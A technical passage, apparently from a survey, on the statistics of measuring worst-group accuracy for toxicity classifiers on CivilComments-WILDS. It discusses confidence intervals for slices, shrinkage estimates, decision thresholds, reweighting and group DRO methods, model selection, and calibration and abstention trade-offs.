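Someone choosing a training method needs to know how much its results vary between seeds, but a site that has already chosen one trained classifier only needs to consider sampling error, because its classifier is fixed.

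### Minimum slice sizes

The simplest protection against noisy slices is to leave out the small ones. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is ±12.0 points for a slice of 50 comments (Surana's minimum), ±8.5 for 100 (Mansouri's) and ±3.8 for 500 (the benchmark's). A minimum of 50 or 100 comments removes the noisiest estimates but still leaves in slices that can have the lowest accuracy by chance.

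Higher minimum slice sizes exclude more groups. In a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues found 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, a minimum of 10 patients would exclude 8, and a minimum of 25 would exclude nearly half. Lum and colleagues warn that such rules can further marginalize groups that are already marginalized, because nobody then measures how the model treats them. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) add that models tend to be less reliable on small groups, so evaluation is weakest for the groups that most need it.

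Minimum sizes can also reward having less data. If the worst slice has 105 comments and the minimum is 100, discarding six of them removes the slice and raises the score. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests and presents experiments in which these metrics give developers an incentive to gather more data instead. A worst-group score could likewise accept a slice only when the evidence shows that its accuracy is high enough. A slice with few comments would then fail until someone collected more.

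A less drastic option is to keep small slices out of the headline score but publish their accuracies with intervals. Readers could see, for example, that accuracy on toxic comments about Hindus was between 40% and 75%, which is imprecise but more useful than no estimate.

### Intervals for the worst slice

A 95% interval for each slice shows how uncertain that slice's accuracy is, but the 16 intervals together do not give 95% confidence about the minimum. If the slices were independent, the chance that at least one interval missed its true value would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

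Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain their true values. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of slices. With 16 slices, each interval may miss its true value only 0.31% of the time, so it must extend 2.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The correction works however the slices overlap, though it may make the intervals wider than necessary.

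The true worst-group accuracy then lies between two numbers:

lowest lower bound ≤ true worst-group accuracy ≤ lowest upper bound

Both inequalities hold regardless of which slice is truly the worst. The first holds because each slice's true accuracy is at least its own lower bound, and so at least the lowest of these bounds. The second holds because the true minimum is no higher than any slice's true accuracy, and so no higher than any upper bound.

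The table applies this to the group DRO classifier, treating the published averages as the accuracies of a single model. It shows the five slices with the lowest lower bounds.

| Slice | Measured accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Christian | 69.2% | 65.4% | 73.0% |
| Toxic, other religions | 72.0% | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Toxic, Muslim | 72.1% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Non-toxic, Black | 72.2% | 69.9% | 74.5% |
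| Toxic, LGBTQ | 73.7% | 70.0% | 77.4% |

The true worst-group accuracy is therefore between 65.4% and 73.0%, with at least 95% confidence. Both limits come from the Christian slice here, but they could come from different slices. If accuracy on the slice for other religions had been 70.5%, the range would have started at that slice's lower bound, about 64.6%.

#### A bootstrap that covers all slices at once

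The bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times from its own comments, can produce tighter bounds because it accounts for overlap between slices. But applying it directly to the minimum makes the bias worse, because each redrawn test set adds new sampling noise to accuracies that already contain some. For the classifier with a true accuracy of 75% in each of 16 independent slices of 520 comments, the measured minimum averages 71.6%, and the minimum over the redrawn sets averages about 70.3%. An interval built from those redrawn minimums would usually lie entirely below 75%.

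Lum and colleagues demonstrate this failure with measures of how much accuracy differs between groups. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 trials. When accuracies differed, they contained it in only 10% to 15% of trials. Intervals that subtracted both layers of noise contained it in 93% or more. On real data, for a model that predicted income, ordinary intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rates by race and age, but the corrected ones included zero. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compares how well hate-speech classifiers' explanations match human ones across groups. It reports bootstrap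 intervals alongside a largest-minus-smallest gap, the kind of measure that Lum's team found to be inflated.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap in a way that avoids this problem. Instead of redrawing the minimum, they estimate how far the measured values could be from the true ones:

1. Redraw the test set with replacement and recompute the accuracy of every group.
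2. Record how far each group's new accuracy is above the original one, scaled for group size, and keep the largest of these gaps.
3. Repeat many times and find the value that the largest gap exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. Subtract that value, scaled back to each group's size, from each measured accuracy.

The results are lower bounds that hold for all groups at once in large samples. Because each redraw changes all the slices together, shared comments affect them as they would in a new sample. In one example with 4,000 data points, Cherian and Candès computed bounds for 1,275 overlapping groups, each defined by a range of one variable. The model's prediction sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, they contained it at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2. The guarantee was weaker for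 the narrower ranges, which contained less data.

In this example, groups below a limit of 1% of the data received a cruder scaling that keeps the bounds valid but makes them loose. Three of the benchmark's toxic slices fall below this limit. For the smallest, at 0.39% of the test set, the bound would be roughly four times as far from the measured accuracy as with a limit low enough to include it. The auditor can lower the limit, but the method is less reliable when it has to estimate the noise in tiny groups.

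Cherian and Candès also offer a less strict method for finding groups that need attention. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 subgroups. The method flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was at least five points above average, while limiting the expected share of wrong flags to 10%. They reason that wrongly declaring a model fair does more harm than wrongly flagging a group to investigate. A moderation team could use the method to decide which slices to examine first.

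#### Choosing the slice after seeing the results

An ordinary confidence interval for the slice with the lowest accuracy is commonly reported but misleading, because it ignores that the slice was chosen for its low accuracy. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), which studies who benefits most from a treatment, addresses the same problem for the subgroup with the largest estimated effect, using a correction by Andrews and colleagues. The correction identifies which true values would plausibly produce the observed estimate, given that it was the largest. The same calculation would work for the slice with the lowest accuracy.

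A simpler method is to find the worst slice on one half of the test set and measure its accuracy on the other half. If all slices have a true accuracy of 75%, the second measurement averages exactly 75%. If their true accuracies differ, the slice chosen on the first half is sometimes not the worst one, so the second measurement is on average a little above the true minimum. The method also halves the number of comments available for each step.

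Newer tools make some of these precautions routine, mostly in medicine. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) computes Wilson intervals for each subgroup and corrects its tests for the number of comparisons. It fixes the comparisons in advance, testing each subgroup against people who differ from it on every defining attribute, because choosing comparisons after seeing the results would make false findings more likely. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals, and compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, with a Bonferroni correction. These tests show whether a group differs from others but do not bound the lowest accuracy, so a worst-group score still needs simultaneous intervals.

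### Comparing two classifiers on the same comments

When two classifiers take the same test, part of the sampling error cancels out. Difficult comments lower both scores, so the difference between the scores is more certain than either score. Sutariya and Petersen point out that comparing groups is a different statistical problem from comparing models, because the groups consist of different people.

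Only the comments on which the two classifiers disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, in a slice of 520 comments, classifier A gets 375 right (72.1%) and classifier B gets 390 right (75.0%). If b is the number that only B gets right and a the number that only A gets right, then:

difference = (b − a) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

| Comments only B gets right | Comments only A gets right | Difference and 95% margin |
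|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.9 ± 2.2 points |
| 85 | 70 | 2.9 ± 4.7 points |

The improvement is probably real in the first row but could easily be chance in the second, even though both rows have the same two accuracies. If the classifiers had been tested on different comments, the margin would have been ±5.4 points. Researchers need the individual predictions to make this comparison, because published accuracies alone do not show how often two classifiers disagree.

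Comparing two classifiers by worst-group accuracy is complicated because they may have different worst slices. A paired bootstrap handles this by resampling the comments, computing both minimums on the same resample, and recording the difference. The downward bias in the minimums cancels if it affects both classifiers equally, but not if one has many slices close to its minimum and the other has a single bad slice. The differences in each slice are therefore worth publishing too.

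Octadion and colleagues show how much a paired comparison can change a conclusion. In five of their eight settings, the training method with the highest worst-group accuracy was not the one whose label sets were most reliable for the worst group. A paired bootstrap confirmed the difference in only one of the five, where it was 1.4 points, so the results don't show that the two goals often conflict.

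Researchers comparing training methods rather than two finished classifiers also have to account for variation between seeds. Either method can produce an unusually good or bad model by chance, and a paired test on one model from each would not detect this.

### Borrowing information from other slices

The usual method estimates accuracy on each slice from that slice's comments alone. But toxic comments about Black women have something in common with other toxic comments about Black people or about women. Herlihy and colleagues propose structured regression, which uses such connections to improve the estimates for small groups.

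It starts with the measured accuracy of each combination of attributes and fits a model that adds up several effects. In the diabetes data, there was one effect for each of the four race categories, four age bands and two genders, one for each of the 32 combinations, and seven for medical information. The fit minimizes

sum over groups of (predicted − measured)² / variance + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects)

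The first part keeps the predictions close to the measured values, especially for large groups, whose variance is small. The second part, a lasso penalty, pushes effects towards zero unless the data support them. The method returns the original measurements when λ is zero and gives every group the same average when λ is very large. The team chose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the rest.

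To test this, they trained a model to predict whether a diabetes patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the true values. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures for each of the 32 groups, including accuracy and the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate). Structured regression had substantially lower errors than the usual method, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than the usual method's.

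Two older methods, the James-Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, did about as well. Both move each measurement towards the overall average, and empirical Bayes moves the noisiest ones furthest. The eight toxic slices under group DRO have an average accuracy of 74.3%. A simplified empirical Bayes calculation raises the estimated accuracy from 72.0% to 72.6% on toxic comments about other religions and from 69.2% to 69.9% on toxic comments about Christians. The minimum goes up by 0.7 points, which offsets some of its downward bias. Herlihy and colleagues prefer structured regression mainly because it can use additional information and has established ways to compute intervals.

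Pooling can mislead when a group really is an exception. If a classifier did far worse on comments about Black women than its results for Black people and for women would suggest, and the sample contained only a few such comments, the method would move the accuracy estimate for those comments towards the average and make the problem look smaller. The team tested the method only on hospital data and speech recognition. Its groups also did not overlap, so an auditor of the benchmark would have to apply the method to the separate combinations of identities instead of the 16 slices.

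Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference in false negative rates between the patient groups, but the intervals were wide. They concluded that the sample was too small to show whether the model treated the groups equally.

#### Bayesian estimates

Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, describe a Bayesian method that is easy to adapt to slices. Before seeing the data, the auditor chooses a Beta distribution to describe which accuracies are plausible, with two parameters, α and β. After the classifier gets r comments right and w wrong, the updated distribution is

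Beta(α + r, β + w)

With α and β both set to 1, a classifier that gets 20 out of 20 comments right has an estimated accuracy of 21/22, or about 95%, instead of 100%. To estimate worst-group accuracy, the auditor draws one possible accuracy for each slice from that slice's distribution, records the lowest, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these lowest values forms a 95% interval for worst-group accuracy.

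Morina and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with six groups, one of which made up 5% of the data. They measured the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates of a positive outcome. The Bayesian estimate was closer to the truth than the bootstrap at every sample size they tried, and its intervals were generally narrower in small samples. The bootstrap had trouble because a resampled dataset could contain nobody from the rare group.

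The method does not remove the bias of the minimum if it treats the slices as unrelated. Like the naive bootstrap, its random draws add noise to measurements that are already noisy. For 16 slices of 520 comments each, all with a true accuracy of 75%, the result would again be about 70.3%. A hierarchical model reduces the bias by estimating how much the slices differ and pulling their estimated accuracies together accordingly. Morina and colleagues describe an earlier model of this kind as elegant but say it takes more computation and careful tuning.

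### Collecting more test comments

Only more data reduces the sampling error without assuming that the slices resemble each other. CivilComments-WILDS has a test set three times the size of the original for this reason. Collecting even more comments at random would be expensive. Halving the margin of error for toxic comments about other religions would take 1,560 more of them. They make up 0.39% of the test set, so researchers would have to label about 400,000 more comments, which would require about four million judgments at ten raters per comment.

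Searching for the rare comments takes less work but can distort the result. If researchers used an existing toxicity classifier to find likely toxic comments, they would mostly collect abuse that classifiers already recognize, and accuracy on the slice would look too high. Selecting comments by the identity they seem to mention, and letting raters judge toxicity, avoids this problem. A search for identity words would still miss indirect references, so researchers would also need some randomly chosen comments.

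Classifiers can also be tested on artificial data. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generative model on a real test set, used it to create more examples from small groups, and evaluated classifiers on these. They also trained several generators and used the disagreement between them to estimate how uncertain the results were. On tables of personal data, this method estimated performance on small groups more accurately than the real test data alone. Text is harder, because each artificial comment also needs a reliable toxicity label, and a generator trained on few comments about Hindus may repeat the same kinds of abuse. The benchmark's designers suggest templates for rare combinations of identities. Templates can produce any number of sentences, but results on a thousand variations of one template are weak evidence of how a classifier handles the comments people write.

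## Decision thresholds, class balance and training for a higher score

Even with the same slices and test comments, a classifier's worst-group accuracy depends on its decision threshold, which researchers usually leave at 0.5. Many training methods that raise worst-group accuracy do so at least partly by making the classifier flag more comments. A site could get some of the same effect by lowering the threshold.

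### Where toxic and non-toxic slices meet

Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so accuracy on every toxic slice falls or stays the same, while accuracy on every non-toxic slice rises or stays the same. Worst-group accuracy is highest at the threshold where the worst toxic slice and the worst non-toxic slice have equal accuracy.

The table shows an invented classifier tested on comments that mention group A (400 harmless, 100 toxic) or group B (900 harmless, 100 toxic).

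| Threshold | Toxic, A | Toxic, B | Harmless, A | Harmless, B | Lowest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 88% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 79.2% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 71% | 91% | 71% | 84.9% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 72% | 80% | 95% | 72% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 62% | 87% | 97% | 62% | 90.6% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 50% | 91.7% |

The worst slice is toxic comments about group B at a threshold of 0.4 and harmless comments about group A at 0.3. If accuracy changes linearly between those thresholds, both slices have an accuracy of 75.8% at about 0.35. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to that point raises worst-group accuracy by almost 14 points without retraining the classifier. Raising it to 0.6 instead maximizes average accuracy, but the classifier then misses half the toxic comments about group B.

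The classifier gives higher scores to comments about group A, so no single threshold suits both groups. With a threshold of about 0.43 for group A and 0.22 for group B, the lowest accuracy would be 81.9%. The six points between 75.8% and 81.9% are lost because the classifier scores the two groups differently. The remaining 18 points are lost because it separates toxic from harmless comments about group A imperfectly.

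The same reasoning gives an upper limit for real results. For DistilBERT trained with group DRO on the two labels, the least accurate toxic slice was comments that mention Christians, at 69.2%, and the least accurate non-toxic slice was comments that mention Black people, at 72.2%. Raising accuracy on the toxic slice would require a lower threshold, which would reduce accuracy on the non-toxic one, so no single threshold could raise worst-group accuracy above 72.2%. Even separate thresholds for each identity could not raise it above 76.0%, because the two slices for LGBTQ people had accuracies of 73.7% and 76.0%. These limits treat the published averages as results from one classifier. A score above 76.0% would require a classifier that is better at separating toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

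After standard training of a DistilBERT model, Surana set a separate decision threshold for each identity to bring its error rate closer to that of background comments, which mention no identity. The gap barely changed for comments that mention white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for comments that mention Muslims. These error rates combine false positives and false negatives, so the experiment does not show how separate thresholds would affect worst-group accuracy.

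### Class balance in the 2021 results

The 2021 release of CivilComments-WILDS included a comparison of seven ways to train DistilBERT. Two of these, CORAL and IRM, add penalties that encourage a model to rely on features that work similarly in every group.

| Method | Groups balanced in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 92.2% | 56.0% |
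| Class reweighting | Toxic, non-toxic | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | Toxic, non-toxic | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Reweighting | Label and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | Label and mention of Black people | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | Label and mention of Black people | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | Label and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Class reweighting, which uses no identity information, raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points. The best method with identity information added another 0.8 points, less than its standard deviation of 2.0 points across training runs. With plain reweighting, dividing the groups further by mention of Black people lowered the score by three points.

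Class reweighting has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. At the archive's 8% toxicity rate, balancing the labels multiplies the model's odds of toxicity by about 11.5. A threshold of 0.5 on its scores then corresponds to a threshold of 1 / (1 + 11.5), or about 8%, on the true probability. The match is only approximate because retraining also changes which features a network learns.

Full balancing can also go too far. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, tuning each method in the same way. Without identity labels in training or validation, their BERT models reached the following scores on Civil Comments:

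| Training | Extra weight on toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 63.2% |
| Square-root reweighting | About 2.2 | 68.6% |
| Full class reweighting | About 4.7 | 59.3% |

The weights come from their training data, which had about 4.7 harmless entries for every toxic one. If full balancing pushed the classifier past the meeting point, we would expect a peak in the middle, based on the threshold example. The results table doesn't include the slice accuracies that could confirm that full balancing went past this point, and the benchmark's own balanced models did not go past it.

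The standard-training score of 63.2% is also not directly comparable with the benchmark's 56.0%. Yang and colleagues' training set has 148,304 entries, which is the sum of the benchmark's 16 training slices. It therefore leaves out comments that mention none of the eight identities and counts a comment twice if it mentions two. About 18% of the entries are toxic, a larger share than in the full archive.

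### Rare toxic comments or identity bias

Because balancing the classes alone raised the score so much, a low worst-group accuracy may only reflect how rare toxic comments were in training. A classifier that rarely flags comments will do badly on toxic comments about Christians, but also on insults that mention no group.

Comparing each slice with background comments that have the same label can separate the two explanations.

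| Main cause of the errors | Toxic slices compared with toxic background comments | Non-toxic slices compared with non-toxic background comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments were rare in training | Similar accuracy, low in both | Similar accuracy, high in both |
| The classifier treats the mention as a sign of toxicity | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |

After standard training, the benchmark's classifier caught 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions. If it caught a similar share of toxic background comments, the low score would have little to do with religion. If it caught 85% of them, the comments on religion would be harder for it to classify for some reason, such as subtler abuse. The designers' table of slice accuracies has no row for background comments, so it doesn't show which is the case.

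Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) favor the class-balance explanation in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They point out that harmless comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so the main imbalance across the 16 slices is between labels. In the standard bird photographs, by contrast, the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, are within each label, so balancing the labels does not make up for their rarity.

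The appendix of *Change is Hard* measures the difference with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when identity and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The value is 0.67 for the bird photographs and 0.02 for Civil Comments. But the Civil Comments data leave out background comments, so the 0.02 reflects how toxicity varies among the eight identities, not how much mentioning an identity raises the odds of toxicity.

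Surana's ranking results suggest that identity bias is present too. After standard training, a randomly chosen toxic comment scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 94.0% of the time. This fell to 78.0% when the harmless comment mentioned white people and the toxic one did not, and to 76.4% in the same comparison for Black people. Toxic comments that mentioned white people outscored harmless comments that did not 94.8% of the time. A classifier that treats the mention as a sign of toxicity would produce this asymmetry. Changing the threshold cannot correct it, because the order of the scores stays the same.

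### How the training methods work

#### Group DRO

Group DRO gives each training group a weight and repeats three steps for every batch of comments:

1. Compute the average loss L of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

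Suppose η is 0.001, the loss is 0.9 on toxic comments and 0.2 on harmless ones, and the two weights start equal. If the losses stayed the same, toxic comments would have about twice the weight of harmless ones after 1,000 batches, because exp(0.001 × 0.7 × 1,000) is about 2. In practice, the loss on toxic comments falls as they gain weight, which slows the shift.

The outcome depends heavily on η and on the choice of groups. Surana reduced η from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilize training, but background comments, which mention none of the identity groups the method is meant to protect, still held 83% of the total weight.

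#### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting or DFR, is based on the assumption that a network learns useful features from standard training but combines them badly. A network like BERT converts a comment into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines those numbers into a score. Researchers train the whole network in the standard way, then retrain only the last layer on comments weighted so that each group counts equally.

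DFR's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which comments it uses in the second step. It was 70.1% when DFR retrained on validation comments but only 58.0% when it retrained on the original training comments, according to results that two 2026 papers quote from earlier work. One likely reason is that the network already fits its training comments closely, so they reveal little about the mistakes it will make on new ones.

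*UNMASK* replaces the identity labels with shortcut features that its search procedure finds in the text. Retraining the last layer with groups based on these features raised worst-group accuracy on the 16 slices from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's best result came from leaving out the one feature that failed a test of whether it affected predictions, but the 1.2-point gain is well within the variation across three training runs.

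#### ProME

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage before last-layer retraining and does not use identity labels for the training comments.

1. After a short period of ordinary training, average the network's representations of toxic comments and of harmless comments to get one "prototype" for each label.
2. For each training comment, subtract its similarity to the opposite label's prototype from its similarity to its own label's prototype. A low result means that the comment looks unlike others with its label, as a harmless comment full of identity words might.
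3. Split the comments into two halves at the median of this difference.
4. Continue training with penalties that discourage the classifier from working better on one half than on the other.
5. Save the network at several points. For each saved version, retrain the last layer on validation comments, with equal weight on all 16 slices, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

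The last step addresses the common problem that choosing a version of the network before retraining could discard one with good features but a poor last layer.

#### Weighting comments by optimal transport

POTER, a method by Jo and colleagues, trains the classifier only once but gives each comment its own weight. Its reference set consists of validation comments that contradict the shortcut, namely harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that mention none. For each label, POTER compares the training comments with this set using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

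The calculation gives each training comment a value f, which is low if comments like it are scarcer in the training data than in the reference set. The comment's weight is proportional to exp(−f / τ), where τ controls how much the weights differ. The researchers then adjust the weights so that toxic and harmless comments have equal total weight.

POTER's reference set for this benchmark contains no toxic comments that mention an identity, which is a weakness because these comments make up eight of the 16 slices. Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 71.0%, so POTER does not beat simpler methods here. The method does better on image datasets, where the shortcut is stronger.

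### The best scores so far

The table lists the methods with a worst-group accuracy of at least 71% in the papers on ProME and POTER, including the older methods they compare against, and the best result from *UNMASK*. LEIA adjusts the classifier's output in the directions where its errors concentrate. LISA trains on blends of two comments that share a label but differ in identity, or share an identity but differ in label. GIC and XRM infer the groups and then apply group DRO. RWG samples the training comments so that each group appears equally often. GSR retrains the last layer using estimates of how much each training comment influences the result. PDE starts training on a small set with balanced groups and gradually adds the other comments.

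| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Scored on | Identity labels in training | Identity labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.7% | 16 slices | No | To retrain the last layer and choose the model |
| LEIA | 72.9% | 16 slices | No | Yes |
| LISA | 72.6% | As in its original paper | Yes | Yes |
| GIC | 72.5% | 16 slices | No | Yes |
| XRM with group DRO | 72.2% | As in its original paper | No | No |
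| *UNMASK*, RoBERTa | 72.1% | 16 slices | Groups from text features | Not listed with the result |
| RWG | 72.0% | As in its original paper | Yes | Yes |
| GSR | 71.7% | As in its original paper | No | To retrain the last layer and choose the model |
| PDE | 71.5% | As in its original paper | Yes | Yes |
| POTER | 71.0% | 16 slices | No | A flag for any identity |

All the methods except ProME score within two points of each other and at most four points above the class reweighting of 2021. Identity labels explain little of the difference, since XRM uses none and scores within half a point of LISA, which uses them in both training and validation. Most of the competing scores in the ProME and POTER papers come from earlier publications, so the order of the nine methods below ProME is uncertain.

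ProME scores 78.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across ten training runs, which is 5.8 points above LEIA. Its score is also above the 76.0% ceiling for the older DistilBERT classifier with separate thresholds, so ProME's BERT model appears to be better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, not just flagging more comments.

It is unclear which part of ProME is responsible. In a shorter experiment on Civil Comments, Wang and colleagues varied how they split the training comments and whether they used the penalties. The variants differed by 10.0 points before last-layer retraining but by only 0.3 points after it. The new training stage therefore seems to matter little once the last layer has been retrained, yet ordinary last-layer retraining reached only 70.1% in earlier work. A direct comparison with the same BERT model, training schedule and choice of saved versions would help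 explain the difference. The results table gives no average accuracy for ProME, so readers cannot tell whether the higher score came with lower accuracy on comments outside the slices.

### Choosing models by worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and stopping points, then keep the one that does best on validation comments. Yang and colleagues tested how the choice of validation measure affects the result. For each measure, they compared the chosen model's worst-group accuracy on the test set with the highest they could have achieved by using the test set to choose the model. None of the measures below requires identity labels.

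| Measure used to choose the model | Worst-group accuracy lost on Civil Comments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worse of the two labels | 3.2 points |
| Average of the accuracies on the two labels | 3.5 points |
| How well scores rank toxic above harmless comments | 8.2 points |
| Average accuracy | 13.7 points |

The loss in worst-group accuracy from choosing models by average accuracy is about as large as the gain from class reweighting in 2021. Average accuracy favors models that flag few comments, as the threshold example shows. The losses varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 points, but the pattern also held on most of the other datasets.

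A fair comparison between training methods must use the same measure to choose every model, including the one trained the standard way. If researchers choose a new method's settings by worst-group accuracy but leave standard training at its usual settings, some of the improvement comes from the choice of settings. The description "no identity labels in training" can also be misleading, because most methods in the table of best scores still need identity labels for the validation comments.

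The chosen model's validation score tends to be too high because the choice depends partly on luck. The test score avoids this problem if researchers have not used the test set for any choices. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, for example, selects models on the official validation set and reports results on the official test set. ProME uses its validation comments both to retrain the last layer and to choose the model, which can favor versions that fit those comments too closely. That could lead to a worse choice, but it would not inflate the test score.

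Small validation slices also make the choice of models and settings less reliable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately tested image classifiers with very little data and few examples of minority groups. They concluded that having so few of those examples made it hard to choose models and settings reliably. CivilComments-WILDS has far more validation data, but researchers who add slices for rare identities would face the same difficulty.

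### What a higher score costs

#### More false alarms

In the 2021 results, class reweighting lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, which is about 3,200 more mistakes on the test set. Because most comments are harmless, even a small increase in the false positive rate adds many wrong flags.

Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, shows this drawback. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises worst-group accuracy from 62% to 72% but lowers precision from 64% to 56%. The published slice accuracies for DistilBERT with group DRO show a similar problem. Among test comments that mention Christians, the classifier correctly flags about 872 toxic comments and wrongly flags about 895 harmless ones. Just over half of its flags in this group are wrong, even though it classifies 92.6% of the harmless comments correctly.

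Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off across datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning precision on the label where it is lowest. They also report a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, the mismatch between a model's scores and actual outcomes. They call this a trade-off too, but lower calibration error is better, so it is unclear whether calibration improved or worsened as worst-group accuracy rose.

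#### Ranking and calibration

Surana grouped comments by label and first-mentioned identity, then compared standard training, reweighting and group DRO. The experiment used 160,000 comments for training and 20,000 for validation. In reweighting, each comment had a weight of N / (G × n), capped at 50, where N is the total number of comments, G the number of groups and n the number of comments in that comment's group. Unlike class reweighting, this method uses identity labels.

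The table gives the results for comments that mention white people, where the differences were among the largest.

| Result | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments ranked below toxic background comments | 78.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Toxic comments ranked above harmless background comments | 94.8% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
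| Calibration error on background comments | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Harmless comments with a score above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Both alternatives to standard training made harmless comments about white people less likely to score above toxic background comments, but they also made toxic comments about white people harder to distinguish from harmless background comments. The model's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones within each group hardly changed. The methods mainly shifted the groups' scores relative to one another.

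Very high scores matter to sites that automatically remove only comments the classifier rates as almost certainly toxic. In the groups Surana checked, no harmless comment scored above 0.99 after standard training, but 2.5% to 4.3% did after reweighting, depending on the group. The score for "His skin is white like the Clintons", for example, rose from 0.91 to 0.99 with either method. These percentages represent few comments, however. The test set has only 276 comments that mention white people, so the 3.8% of harmless ones that scored above 0.99 after reweighting amount to at most ten.

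Surana concludes that standard training leaves every identity group significantly less well calibrated than the background. Small samples probably explain part of this difference. The calculation sorts comments into 15 bins by score and compares the scores in each bin with the outcomes. In small groups, many bins hold only a few comments, so chance alone produces a mismatch. The gap grew almost steadily as the groups got smaller, and was 0.029 for women (566 comments), 0.085 for Black people (146) and 0.134 for Jews (83). Reweighting increased the gap for white people from 0.077 to 0.232 on the same 276 comments, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

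The conclusion about group DRO is weaker. Surana found no significant calibration gaps between groups, but only because calibration was poor in every group. Background comments also dominated the training weights. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

#### Letting the classifier abstain

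A site can let the classifier decide only the comments it is confident about and leave the rest to human moderators. Surana tested this by ranking comments by confidence, the larger of the score and one minus the score. With standard training, the error rate fell from 5.35% when the classifier decided every comment to 0.75% when it decided only the 70% it was most confident about.

The benefit was uneven. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was for each group than for background comments.

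| Share of comments decided | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Surana concludes that abstaining helps background comments far more than comments that mention identities. The error rate on background comments fell almost to zero once the classifier abstained on half of them, while the error rate on comments about white people stayed above 10% at every level of abstention tested. But most of the gap disappeared for comments about Muslims, women and men, so the conclusion fits comments about white people much better than identity mentions in general.

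Abstaining fails when a classifier is confident about its mistakes. Suppose it gets 20 of 100 comments wrong and is highly confident about 18 of those 20. If it leaves its 30 least confident decisions to moderators, it avoids only two mistakes and gets 18 of the remaining 70 comments wrong, so its error rate rises from 20% to 26%. Similarly, the overall error rate of Surana's group DRO model rose as the model abstained more often.

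Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstaining can lower accuracy for minority groups. Surana's standard model did not show this for the four groups in the table, where every gap was smaller at 70% than at 100%. But both studies show that a lower overall error rate after abstaining does not guarantee a lower one for every group. A site that uses abstention can check this by computing each slice's accuracy on only the comments the classifier still decides, and counting how many comments from each slice it sends to moderators.

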